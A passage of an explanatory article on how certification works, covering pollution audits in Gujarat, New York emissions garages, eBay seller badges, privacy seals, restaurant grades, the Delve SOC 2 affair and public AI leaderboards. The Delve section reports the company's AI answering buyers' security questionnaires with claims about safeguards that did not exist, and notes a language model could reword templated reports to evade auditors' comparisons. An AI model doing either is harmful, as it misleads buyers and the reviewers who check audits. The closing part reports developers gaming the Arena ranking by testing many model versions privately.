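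Gujarat adopted much of the package. The board approved changes in 2012, and its revised scheme of January 2015 included random assignment, a set fee and rechecks by academic experts, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, had supported the study. Factories now pay for the audits but can't bargain over the fee. J-PAL adds that software makes the assignments, so neither officials nor auditors can influence them. Neither organisation lists an accuracy bonus among the new rules, although the timing evidence suggests the bonus helped.

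### More garages, more passes

The Gujarat experiment took away the client's choice of examiner, while vehicle tests in New York State show what happens when clients have more examiners to choose from. New York licenses private garages to test cars' emissions, and drivers can go to any of them. The state fixes the price at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete by charging less.

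In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. They measured competition by counting the other test garages within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks), which averaged 1.6. They compared pass rates, controlling for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the part of the state and year in which it was tested.

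Each additional rival raised a garage's pass rate by 0.09 percentage points. Since 93 per cent of cars pass anyway, that amounts to about one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise fail. The first rival had roughly three times the average effect. Bennett and colleagues estimate that competition led garages to pass at least 39,000 more cars over the four years. Those cars could do disproportionate damage, since other research found that the worst 5 per cent of cars produce half of all vehicle emissions.

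To distinguish cheating from other possible causes of a higher pass rate, the study looked at cars that are easier to pass dishonestly. In these tests, the mechanic connects to the car's onboard computer, which records faults in the emissions system. A mechanic can erase the fault codes just before the test, but this also resets several readiness indicators, which turn on again only after the car has been driven for a while. Cars from 1996 to 2000 could take the test with two indicators off, and newer cars with only one, so cheating this way was much easier with older cars.

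| | Change in pass rate for each extra rival |
|---|---|
| Cars from 1996 to 2000 | +0.25 points |
| Cars from 2001 onwards | About zero |
| Luxury cars | About zero |
| Garages in their first year of testing | +0.29 points |
| Established garages | +0.07 points |

Owners of luxury cars were less likely to switch garages, so a garage had less to gain by pleasing them. New garages had few regular customers and couldn't use low prices to attract more, and 40 per cent stopped testing within a year. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, did not pass more cars when there were more garages nearby.

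Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't strictly prove cause and effect, because garages choose where to open. But another explanation would have to account for why rivals mattered for a car built in 2000 and not for one built in 2001. In *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, Habte and Holm (2022) examined 22.5 million Swedish car inspections with methods meant to separate the effect of competition from other local differences. They also found more leniency where competition was strong, even though Sweden had designed its system to discourage leniency.

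### Why leniency wins customers

In New York, drivers whose car failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the next year. The test fee is small, but repairs are profitable. A 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee needed about $2,200 of service and repairs a year, and garages typically kept half of such revenue after direct costs. If failing a Jeep lowers the chance that its owner returns by just 5 percentage points, the garage can expect to lose about $55 over the next year, which is more than the test fee. A failed test can also bring in repair work immediately, but the owner can take the car elsewhere.

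Competition improves most services because customers leave providers who serve them badly. In emissions testing, however, drivers want a pass, and a false one mainly harms other people who breathe the exhaust. When drivers leave a strict garage for a lenient one, competition rewards lenient testing rather than accurate testing.

Legal requirements make this worse. In Strausz's model, a certifier caught lying loses its business because buyers stop paying extra for what it has certified. But a New York driver needs the certificate to keep the car on the road, whether or not anyone believes it, so a garage exposed as lenient could gain customers unless the state closes it. New York carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of garages in 2010 and revoked or suspended 175 licences, roughly one garage in 60.

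Bennett and colleagues suggest that New York's fixed prices for vehicle tests may have encouraged cheating because testers couldn't compete honestly by charging less. But Gujarat's auditors could set their own prices, and competition pushed their fees below the cost of taking samples. Corporate credit ratings may also have become less reliable as Fitch gained business, though the evidence is disputed. Where customers want leniency, Bennett and colleagues think it may be better to have fewer inspectors with higher profits, or to police areas with many rivals more closely.

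### The costs of assigning auditors

Random assignment removes the reward for leniency, but changing auditors also loses their knowledge of the client. This matters little for sampling a chimney, which any qualified team can do, but a financial auditor has to learn a client's books. Suppose that learning takes 100 hours and each year's audit another 200. Assigning a new auditor every year would take 300 hours a year, while keeping one for five years would take an average of 220. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases, though that also gives the client more time to win the auditor over. Assigning auditors to AI companies would involve the same trade-off, because outsiders need time to understand a developer's systems.

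Assigning auditors to factories can also weaken the auditors' reason to invest in better staff and equipment. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *What Does Reputation Buy* (2013) that some auditors were accurate even under Gujarat's old system. These auditors seem to have earned more, although the estimates are imprecise, and their clients received fewer costly penalties. The researchers suspect that factories were paying for a respected name that kept the regulator away. That is a dubious reason to reward quality, but under a fixed fee and random assignment, a better auditor earns no more and wins no extra clients. A bonus for accuracy can restore the reward if someone can repeat the measurement, but an auditor's judgement that a factory is well managed is much harder to score.

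The system also depends on who assigns the auditors. In the experiment, the researchers assigned them. A regulator might give favoured factories lenient auditors, and in India it may have a financial reason to do so. Fees for operating permits are the largest source of income for several state pollution boards, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025).

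In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) introduced national rules for environmental auditors. The rules call for auditors to be assigned at random and bar them from having financial ties to the companies they examine. But they also let companies choose their own auditors for some audits, and they leave the size and payment of fees to later guidelines. A new agency will certify the auditors and monitor their work. Debadityo Sinha of the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, an Indian think tank, told Mongabay India that the agency could give in to pressure from industry or government unless it is kept independent.

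## Seller badges, privacy seals and restaurant grades

Online shops can usually choose whether to seek a badge, whereas New York drivers must get an emissions certificate. The value of an optional label therefore depends on who wants it as well as on how carefully the certifier checks. Such labels appeal to honest newcomers whom nobody knows yet, but also to cheats who can't win trust any other way.

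### What a badge is worth on eBay

eBay introduced its "Top-Rated Seller" badge in Britain in September 2009. To earn it, a seller needed at least 100 sales or £2,000 of revenue in the past year, 98 per cent positive feedback, high average ratings and very few one- or two-star ratings. Buyers could see a seller's averages, but eBay also knew how often individual sales had gone badly wrong, which buyers couldn't see. As with Freelancer.com's reputation score, sellers couldn't pay for the badge or shop around for another certifier. eBay reassessed sellers every month, so one who began sending out faulty goods would soon lose the badge.

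Badged sellers might sell more simply because they are better. In *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification* (2014), Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus tried to isolate the badge's effect by finding cases where the same seller had offered the same item at the same price with and without it. Sellers gained or lost the badge overnight, usually on the 20th of the month, while little else about them changed. The data cover 16.3 million listings by nearly 23,000 sellers.

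eBay's seller badge raised the chance of a sale by 7 per cent, from 27 per cent to about 29 per cent. That figure excludes the extra sales that badged sellers got because eBay showed their listings more often. Buyers were willing to pay about 7 per cent more for an item from a badged seller, or 89 pence on a typical purchase.

Some of this gain came at other sellers' expense. When the share of badged listings in a product category rose by 10 percentage points, an unbadged seller's chance of a sale fell by 0.4 points and a badged seller's by almost twice as much. Unbadged sellers would therefore do better if nobody had a badge, so the 7 per cent gap probably overstates the certificate premium.

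The badge was worth much more to some sellers than to others. Each row of the table compares the top and bottom quarters of the listings.

| Where the badge helped more | Where it helped less | Ratio of the effects |
|---|---|---|
| Few badged listings in the category | Many badged listings | 2.5 |
| Sales spread over many sellers | Sales concentrated in a few sellers | More than 2 |
| Seller with a short feedback record | Seller with a long record | More than 2 |

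Elfenbein and colleagues explain the first result by differences in risk. eBay set the same standard everywhere, so badges were rare where good service was hard to provide, and buyers there had the most to learn from one. The second result arises because each seller in a crowded category starts with few sales, so the same number of extra buyers is a larger proportional gain. This result is the least secure of the three, because its size depends heavily on how one measures concentration. The third arises because feedback and the badge give buyers much the same information.

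### Raising the standard

On its American site, eBay replaced its "Powerseller" badge with one that was harder to earn, and the share of sellers with a badge fell from about 10 per cent to 4 per cent. *Raising the Bar* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019) uses this change to study what happens when a certifier becomes stricter.

Suppose a market has equal numbers of excellent, middling and poor sellers, whose goods are worth £10, £6 and £2. Buyers see only which sellers have the badge, and they pay each group, badged and unbadged, the average value of its goods.

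| Seller | Price when excellent and middling sellers have the badge | Price when only excellent sellers have it |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | £8 | £10 |
| Middling | £8 | £4 |
| Poor | £2 | £4 |

The stricter badge helps excellent sellers, who no longer share it with middling ones. It also helps poor sellers, because a missing badge is no longer such a bad sign. Middling sellers lose unless they can improve enough to qualify.

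Prices on eBay moved in these directions. More new sellers entered over the next six months in the product categories where the new standard removed the most badges. Their average quality was still higher up to a year later. The improvement came from the best fifth of entrants. The model also predicts more very poor entrants, but the evidence was too weak to rule out chance. Among existing sellers, only those who lost the badge and won it back within three months clearly improved their service. Hui and colleagues roughly estimate that buyers were 2 per cent better off overall.

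A stricter badge isn't always better. Xiang Hui said in *Market design and third-party certificates* (American Economic Association, 2023) that a ride-hailing platform might benefit from lowering its standards, because passengers need only an adequate driver.

A certifier also has to decide what to measure. In 2016 eBay removed most buyer reports from the badge's criteria, partly because a blameless seller could lose the badge over a courier strike, according to the American Marketing Association's *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do* (2026). Hui, Jin and Liu write in *Designing Quality Certificates* (2022) that buyers' ratings are closer to what future buyers care about, but that sellers may make less effort if luck affects their score.

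### A privacy seal that attracted the wrong websites

TRUSTe sold seals to websites that promised to handle personal data properly. Its early members were reputable companies that hoped private certification would spare them government regulation. Microsoft and eBay displayed the seal. Websites paid up to $7,999 a year and largely assessed themselves.

*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared websites certified by TRUSTe with half a million other popular sites. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company Edelman advised, whose software entered a fresh email address in each site's sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. The software also installed the programs a site offered and scanned them for spyware. By these tests, 50 of the 924 certified sites (5.4 per cent) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of uncertified sites. Signing up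 at one certified site led to 485 emails a week.

Sites with forms and downloads can fail such tests in more ways than simpler sites can, but certified sites still did worse when Edelman compared only sites with those features. TRUSTe objected that he hadn't explained his assumptions and that SiteAdvisor tended to be too harsh. It also said that some of the four offenders he had named were no longer members, but leaving out all four would lower the figure only to 5.0 per cent. A fairer objection is that TRUSTe's rules didn't forbid heavy emailing or bundled advertising software, so some of these sites may have deserved the seal under those rules, though visitors who took it as a general mark of safety were still misled.

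A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones.

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. A seal costs $5,000 a year. An honest site gains $6,000 from displaying it. A dishonest site gains $20,000, because visitors would otherwise stay away and each one it tricks is worth a lot. If every applicant gets the seal, both sites buy it. Raising the fee to $7,000 makes matters worse, since the honest site drops out and the dishonest one stays. But suppose the certifier keeps the fee at $5,000, charges it even to applicants who fail, and catches four in five dishonest applicants. The dishonest site no longer applies, because it is so likely to fail that its expected gain is only $4,000,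 less than the fee. The honest site still applies.

TRUSTe also did little to find cheats after certifying them. It had reportedly revoked two seals in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything. The bad certificates were discovered because SiteAdvisor's software was, in effect, back-checking the whole web.

Edelman suggests that visitors kept trusting such a poor guide, and websites kept paying for it, because many visitors learn slowly and judge a seal by its earlier members. None of TRUSTe's first 61 members was untrustworthy, but by January 2006, 3.4 per cent of its 1,554 members were. He had to judge past members by their later behaviour, so this trend is less certain than the main comparison.

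A rival seal, BBBOnLine, also charged the sites it certified, up to $7,000 a year. It required sites to have a satisfactory complaints record with a local Better Business Bureau, part of a long-standing American network that handles complaints about businesses. Only 3 of its 287 members in the sample were untrustworthy. Edelman credits the stricter checks for this. But with so few members, the difference from uncertified sites could be due to chance, and it disappeared when he compared only sites with forms or downloads, so the evidence in favor of BBBOnLine is weaker than the evidence against TRUSTe.

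### Marks for sale on social media

Social media platforms sell attention as well as certificates. Twitter, now X, used to give its blue tick to accounts it had verified as notable and authentic, but in November 2022 it began selling verified status by subscription. In *Selling Certification, Content Moderation, and Attention*, Bar-Isaac, Deb and Mitchell (2025) ask when a platform would want to sell such a mark and whether selling it leaves users worse off.

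In the model, creators pay the platform for views and for a label. The platform can tell good content from bad, but viewers can't until they have read it. The supply of bad content is unlimited, partly because software can produce it. Viewers know what share of the content under each label is good and give more attention to labels with a higher share.

Suppose each batch of views the platform gives a creator costs it $2 in lost advertising. A hobbyist who makes good videos would pay $1 for a batch that gets viewers' full attention, and a spammer would pay $10. If the platform labels everything accurately, nobody looks at the spam, so the spammer pays nothing. The hobbyist's $1 doesn't cover the $2 cost, so the platform shows neither. If it gives both the same label and shows them equally often, viewers give each half as much attention. The hobbyist then pays 50 cents and the spammer pays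 $5, and the $5.50 total exceeds the $4 cost of the two batches.

So the platform uses the hobbyist's good work to make the spam worth looking at. Creators who would pay a lot for attention still get a label that no bad content shares, because mixing spam with their work would cost the platform too much. Viewers may gain because they see the hobbyist's videos, which accurate labelling would have left out. But they may lose if the platform also mixes spam with good content it would have shown anyway. Bar-Isaac and colleagues therefore find no general answer to whether regulators should ban the sale of marks. In 2024 the European Commission announced it would seek remedies against X for selling them.

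The model also suggests why a platform might start selling marks when advertising weakens. If each batch of views could earn $3 from advertisers, the shared label would bring in $5.50 but cost $6, so the platform wouldn't offer it. If each batch could earn only $2, the label would be profitable.

The model probably overstates the value of paid marks, since it assumes that viewers know exactly how much bad content each label covers. Someone who learned to trust the tick when Twitter awarded it free would, like TRUSTe's slow learners, trust new holders because of the old ones.

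### Grades in restaurant windows

Restaurants in Los Angeles County could not choose their inspectors, and in most of the county they could not hide the result. After a television report in November 1997 showed hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens, the county's health inspectors began in January 1998 to issue a grade card after each visit. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. Each city decided whether restaurants had to display the card in the window, and most soon required it.

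*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that compulsory grade cards raised inspection scores by 4.4 points, or about 5 per cent, after allowing for changes in the scoring rules. Before the cards, a restaurant's takings didn't respond to its hygiene score. Afterwards, takings rose by 5.7 per cent at A restaurants and 0.7 per cent at B restaurants, and fell by 1 per cent at C restaurants. Diners evidently cared about hygiene but couldn't judge it before the cards.

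Scores could have risen because kitchens were cleaner or because inspectors, who now knew that a B would cost the owner money, were more lenient. Jin and Leslie checked hospital records and found that admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20 per cent relative to the rest of California, which suggested that kitchens had become cleaner. Governments elsewhere cited this finding when they introduced their own grades.

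Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, showed that the fall was more likely due to the waning of a huge salmonella outbreak. The outbreak, traced mainly to one egg ranch, had struck Southern California in the mid-1990s and was fading when the grade cards were introduced. Salmonella cases fell by 20 per cent in Los Angeles County in 1998, but by 41 per cent in neighbouring Orange County, which didn't grade restaurants. When they applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, they found an equally large "effect" there, even though those counties had not introduced grades.

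They also found a flaw in the method's assumption that food poisoning and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. When they corrected this and used the rest of Southern California as the comparison, the effect disappeared.

In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions had fallen relative to central and Northern California. They accepted that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the Los Angeles cards might have improved restaurants across that region. Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found no significant evidence of them. The outbreak is the better explanation, because cases were already falling before 1998 and then fell faster in Orange County than in Los Angeles.

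The health benefit is therefore unproven, though a small one could still exist. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and takings, so those stand. But without the hospital evidence, nobody can say how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens. Some of it may have come from lenient or erratic grading, since Daniel Ho had earlier concluded that differences between inspectors made New York City's grades unreliable.

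*Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the City of San Francisco, also found that diners respond to hygiene scores. Showing the scores online cut purchase intentions by 12 per cent at low-scoring restaurants. A prominent warning cut intentions by a further 9 per cent and made restaurants less likely to receive a second warning.

When restaurants can choose whether to display a grade, those that display one aren't always the best. *Incomplete Disclosure*, a study of a voluntary scheme in Maricopa County, Arizona, found that the better A restaurants tended not to display their grades, while weaker As and better Bs did. The study interprets the better restaurants' choice as a show of confidence. A diner there who avoided every restaurant that didn't display a grade would have missed some of the cleanest kitchens.

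### Labels in a growing crowd

The eBay results suggest that a badge gains value when a market fills with unknown sellers and few of them qualify for it. These results come from comparing product categories within a single year, so they don't directly show what happens as one market grows. If most newcomers earn the badge, it should lose value. Elfenbein and colleagues estimate that the badge's effect on the chance of a sale shrinks by about a third when the share of badged listings rises from 14 to 31 per cent. If a badge becomes too common, the certifier could raise its standard, but middling sellers would then lose the badge.

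Whether a certifier can keep turning bad sellers away depends on where its evidence comes from. On eBay, buyers supply it. More sellers bring more ratings, and a computer can apply the standard to all of them at almost no cost. Los Angeles inspectors visited each restaurant about twice a year, so twice as many restaurants would need twice as many visits. BBBOnLine had the same difficulty with its privacy seal. It built up a backlog of applicants, issued only 631 seals and eventually stopped accepting new applicants. The Better Business Bureau also offered a seal for general reliability, which had some 50,000 members. It examined each of them less closely, and Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy.

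Buyers' ratings can't cover credence qualities, such as whether a website installs hidden tracking software. A certifier needs its own tests for these, and SiteAdvisor used software to run some of them on half a million sites. TRUSTe could have used similar tests on its members, but it would have lost up to $7,999 a year in fees for each site it expelled.

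## The Delve affair and security certificates for software firms

Websites bought TRUSTe's seal to reassure the public. Software firms that sell to other businesses need stronger proof, because a bank or hospital that hands its records to a supplier can't see how well the supplier guards them. American buyers usually ask for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report, in which an accountant examines safeguards such as limits on who can open the customer database and procedures for responding to a break-in.

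In March 2026, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) accused the start-up Delve, which sold fast SOC 2 compliance, of producing SOC 2 reports in bulk from a template. DeepDelver, who is anonymous, worked for a former client of the start-up. The start-up denies the accusation.

### An accountant's opinion on a software firm

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) oversees SOC reports, which date from 2011. State law allows only licensed certified public accountants (CPAs) to sign them. In the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki says a SOC 2 report carries the same level of assurance as an audit of a company's accounts. She objects to the phrase "SOC certification" because the reports differ in scope. An examination can cover some or all of security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality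 and privacy.

The supplier describes its systems in the report and signs a statement that the description is accurate. The auditor tests each safeguard, lists the results and gives an opinion. A Type II report covers how the safeguards worked over a period, typically three months for Delve's clients. The people who set up the safeguards must not write the auditor's part.

The supplier chooses and pays the auditor, so this is a seller-pays market. Buyers still want the report, and some use it to decide whether to do business with a supplier, according to KPMG's *Beyond compliance*. But DeepDelver found that quite a few large companies never looked at the report and just ticked a box, while others sent questionnaires and asked for further proof. This is one supplier's experience, so it doesn't show how common either habit is.

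### Compliance in days

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023 after dropping out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The start-up accelerator Y Combinator backed the company, which soon reached a valuation of $300 million, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech.

Delve is not an accounting firm and can't sign a SOC 2 report. It sold software for preparing the evidence and offered clients a network of auditors. Its salespeople told DeepDelver's employer that AI had cut the work from hundreds of hours to ten. They asked for $15,000, then $6,000 when the employer mentioned a competitor. The lower price also included a certificate under ISO 27001, an international security standard, and a 200-hour penetration test, in which hired hackers attack the client's systems. If the entire $6,000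 had gone to the hackers, they would have earned only $30 an hour. DeepDelver says the test never took place and that Delve accepted an automated scan instead.

By DeepDelver's account, most of the remaining work was accepting ready-made documents, including security policies, a list of ten risks and the minutes of a board meeting that never happened. Clients could also publish a web page showing their safeguards as complete before they had done any work. DeepDelver admits that the employer adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate. People rarely invent such admissions, but a client that has done this also has a motive to blame the supplier.

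### The leaked drafts

In late December 2025, hundreds of Delve's clients received an email claiming that their audit reports were fraudulent and were linked from a publicly accessible spreadsheet. Kaushik replied that human error had exposed a document with links to draft reports, but that the fraud claims were false and every client's report was valid. Employees of several clients then pooled what they knew, and DeepDelver published the results on 19 March 2026.

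IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), a summary by a security research firm, reports the most quoted figure, that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports contained nearly identical boilerplate. DeepDelver had searched the files for particular sentences, and 493 contained one about software that scans devices. This doesn't mean that the 493 reports were nearly identical as a whole, and two honest reports could share such a sentence.

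Other findings are harder to explain. Some draft reports already contained the auditor's tests, results and favourable opinion, although the client had not yet supplied a company description, a network diagram or a signature. Someone had typed "g" as a company name, apparently to try out the system, and the spreadsheet linked to a report on "g" that included an auditor's opinion.

All 259 Type II drafts also gave the same test results. Each stated, for example, that the auditor couldn't check whether the client deleted departing customers' data, because no customers had left. Even if 98 per cent of software firms lose no customers in three months, the chance that 259 independent firms would all keep every customer is about one in 190. The drafts also contained the same sentence about security incidents, with the same word missing.

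One client had replaced the standard description with a detailed account of its own systems, but its draft still listed the same tests as the other clients' drafts. According to the description, the examination covered all five areas, but the tests covered only security. A buyer could have spotted that mismatch by comparing two sections of the report.

### Delve's defence

Delve argues in *Response to misleading claims* that licensed auditors test the safeguards independently and that only they issue the final reports and opinions. Clients can choose their own auditor or one from Delve's network. Delve also argues that standardisation is inherent in compliance work, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier assurance, quoted by DeepDelver, that no two of its reports were the same.

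An honest auditor could start from a draft with the expected results and correct it after testing. DeepDelver therefore compared drafts with the final reports that clients had published, and reported that they differed only in the auditor's digital signature. If auditors had asked each client whether any customers had left, some of the answers should have changed the text. But the leaked files can't show what an auditor did before signing, and the auditors' working papers, which could, are not public.

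On 3 April, Delve's founders called the posts a smear campaign based on fabricated claims and selected screenshots. They said a malicious actor posing as a customer had taken internal data. The next day, according to Infinity Compliance, Delve confirmed that it had parted ways with Y Combinator, and Kaushik apologised for operational gaps during rapid growth. He announced a new auditor network and offered clients free repeat audits. Delve also stopped all automation that interacted with audits, according to a summary of its statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*.

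Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* (2026) quotes a leaked message in which Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, reportedly told members that the accelerator had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. The departure is weak evidence about the audits, because Delve also faced accusations of selling another Y Combinator start-up's open-source software as its own. Delve says the software's licence allowed commercial use.

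An attack on a Delve client is even weaker evidence. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup*, reports that hackers compromised LiteLLM, an open-source tool, and used it to reach Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data to AI companies. LiteLLM's makers had obtained security certificates through Delve, but a careful auditor might have missed the weakness too.

As of December 2026, the exposure of the draft reports, Delve's use of standard text and its break with Y Combinator are not in dispute. Delve still contests the claims that it fabricated evidence and that auditors signed without testing anything. No court, state accountancy board or federal regulator appears to have ruled on either claim.

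### How a template can pass for an audit

Automation can improve an audit because software that connects to a client's systems can collect live records, which are harder to fake than a screenshot. But software can just as easily produce documents describing safeguards nobody has put in place. DeepDelver counted only 14 Delve connections that collected data automatically, while more than 100 others were forms and upload boxes.

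Delve marketed its product as AI, but little of the alleged fabrication needed AI. The board minutes and the list of risks were fixed templates. AI mattered more when a cautious buyer sent a questionnaire as a second check. Delve's AI answered about 70 per cent of the questions for DeepDelver's employer. It used the inaccurate policies as its source, so its answers repeated claims about safeguards that didn't exist.

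An auditor that relies on a platform for referrals also has more to lose by failing a client. Suppose an auditor earns $1,000 a year from each of 400 clients, all sent by one platform. If it fails one client and the platform responds by sending the rest elsewhere, it could lose $400,000 instead of $1,000. DeepDelver claims that more than 99 per cent of Delve's recent clients went through one of two audit firms, and that Delve boasted of never having failed an audit. The prospect of future business keeps the certifier honest in Strausz's model, but here it would give the auditor a reason to be lenient.

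Low fees add to the pressure. When DeepDelver approached one of the two firms directly, a director offered a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate for a total of less than $2,000. At $50 an hour, that would pay for fewer than 40 hours of work on both. As with Gujarat's pollution audits, the price alone is a reason to doubt that anyone did all the tests.

When certificates come from one template, a single leak can expose all of them. Until the leak, confidentiality helped hide the copying. Suppliers share SOC 2 reports only with selected readers, so a buyer might see just one from Delve, and a templated report looks normal until someone compares it with another.

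Enough careful buyers can protect careless ones. Suppose a supplier has ten potential customers, each worth $20,000 in profit, and all ask for a SOC 2 report. A template report costs $6,000, and a thorough examination costs $30,000, including staff time. Customers who read a template report don't buy.

| Customers who read the report | Profit with a template report | Profit with a thorough examination |
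|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | $194,000 | $170,000 |
| 1 of 10 | $174,000 | $170,000 |
| 2 of 10 | $154,000 | $170,000 |

A thorough examination is worth buying for a software firm if two in ten customers read the report, and the other eight benefit without opening it. DeepDelver's employer lost several deals when buyers asked for proof it didn't have. Delve's founders reassured the employer that nearly all of the largest American companies accepted Delve's reports without question.

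### Checking the auditors

The accounting profession had noticed the problem before DeepDelver published. In February 2026 the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* quoted Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman, who said any five reports from some providers would be the same apart from the client's logo. Schellman competes with those providers, but the leaked drafts fit his description.

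The profession usually checks firms through peer review, in which other accountants examine a firm's work. Enrolled firms undergo it every three years, according to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). A firm that signs hundreds of SOC 2 reports a year could therefore issue many bad ones between reviews.

In May 2026 the AICPA warned peer reviewers that examining a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that a reviewer who sees warning signs, such as implausibly short timelines, may respond by comparing about five examinations to look for identical tests and risk assessments. From June, AICPA staff planned to contact reviewers of firms that do SOC 2 work. Separate ethics guidance, in the Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, tells auditors to watch for contracts that give a software platform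 control over their judgement or their access to evidence.

Comparing five reports would expose a firm that copies all of them. If a firm copied only one in five, a random sample of five would include at least two copies only about a quarter of the time. A firm could also evade comparison by using a language model to reword each client's report and vary the invented results. The reviewer would then have to check the client's actual records.

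Peer review also can't cover firms that never enrolled. Pawlicki says unenrolled CPAs and unlicensed people who sign fraudulent SOC reports are breaking state law, but a state board has to find them first. Buyers can do part of this search themselves, because the AICPA runs a public database of firms' peer reviews. Within a week of DeepDelver's post, Marc Rubbinaccio of Secureframe, a rival of Delve, looked up 261 SOC 2 audit firms in such records (*Who Audits the Auditors?*, 2026).

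### Who gained from the affair

Rival platforms were the first to benefit. Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x announced that they were leaving Delve for competitors, according to Inc.'s *The Delve scandal*. Data Phoenix's *Mercor is the most recent victim of a cyberattack* reports that LiteLLM moved to Vanta, another compliance platform, and promised to find an independent auditor. These clients still wanted certificates and bought software to help get them, but their moves don't show that they were willing to pay more for a stricter audit.

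Established firms have tried to use the affair to create demand for their own work. *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters* (2026), by the accounting firm Plante Moran, urges buyers to ask for an auditor's peer review report. The advice is sound, but Plante Moran sells audits. *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026), a press release from the compliance firm RISCPoint, compares the market to Enron's auditor. Neither shows whether trusted auditors have won more clients or raised their fees.

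The limited evidence suggests that buyers' habits changed little. *While tech week talks AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the compliance company Scytale sent an illuminated truck around New York Tech Week to warn start-ups that a missing SOC 2 report was costing them deals. The message was about having the report, and Scytale, which sells compliance, had an interest in saying that customers still cared. The same month, *Rubber-Stamp Audits* (Kelly, 2026) warned company boards that low-cost SOC providers were still multiplying.

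The AICPA has been considering a SOC Quality Center that would give participating audit firms a badge. The badge could help good auditors charge more if someone checks auditors' work closely enough to deny it to bad ones. But buyers who look only for a supplier's SOC 2 badge would have no reason to look for the auditor's badge.

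## Public rankings of AI models

SOC 2 reports are confidential, but anyone can look up how an AI model ranks. A company choosing a chatbot could test several on its own work, but that takes time, and developers release new models every few months. Public rankings do some of this checking once for everybody, so they work as certificates of quality. Some are based on people's votes and others on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a method for marking the answers.

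The best-known ranking by votes began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Its organisers first called it Chatbot Arena, then renamed it LMArena, and now call it Arena.

### How votes become a score

A visitor to Arena types a request, and the site shows answers from two anonymous models of its choosing side by side. The visitor votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad", and only then learns which models wrote them. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out, voters therefore can't favour a model because of its reputation.

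Simply counting wins would penalise models that faced strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that is also common in sports rankings. Each AI model gets a score, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the gap between their scores:

1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400))

Here *A* and *B* are the two scores, and a computer finds the scores that best fit all the votes. A lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) explains. A lead of 100 points means winning 64 per cent of the time. If one model leads a second by 100 points and the second leads a third by 100, the first should beat the third 76 per cent of the time, even if voters have never compared those two directly.

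The votes record which answers people prefer on a quick reading, which may not depend on whether the answers are true. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such rankings measure how persuasive a model is to typical users with typical questions. Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings of AI output, re-examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52 per cent of them. In one, the voter preferred an answer containing a made-up claim about *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge competes with Arena for customers, so its figure needs independent confirmation.

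### Testing many versions and publishing one

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model on Arena and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including those on Arena's separate ranking for image tasks. Google tested 10. This resembles rating shopping, except that the developers took several versions of a product to a single certifier.

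Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. They began the study after noticing that voters rarely saw one of Cohere's models. Outsiders can't see private tests in Arena's published data, so the team collected contests from the live site and identified the hidden models partly from the models' descriptions of themselves.

To measure what a developer gains by submitting several versions of a model, researchers submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model without telling Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

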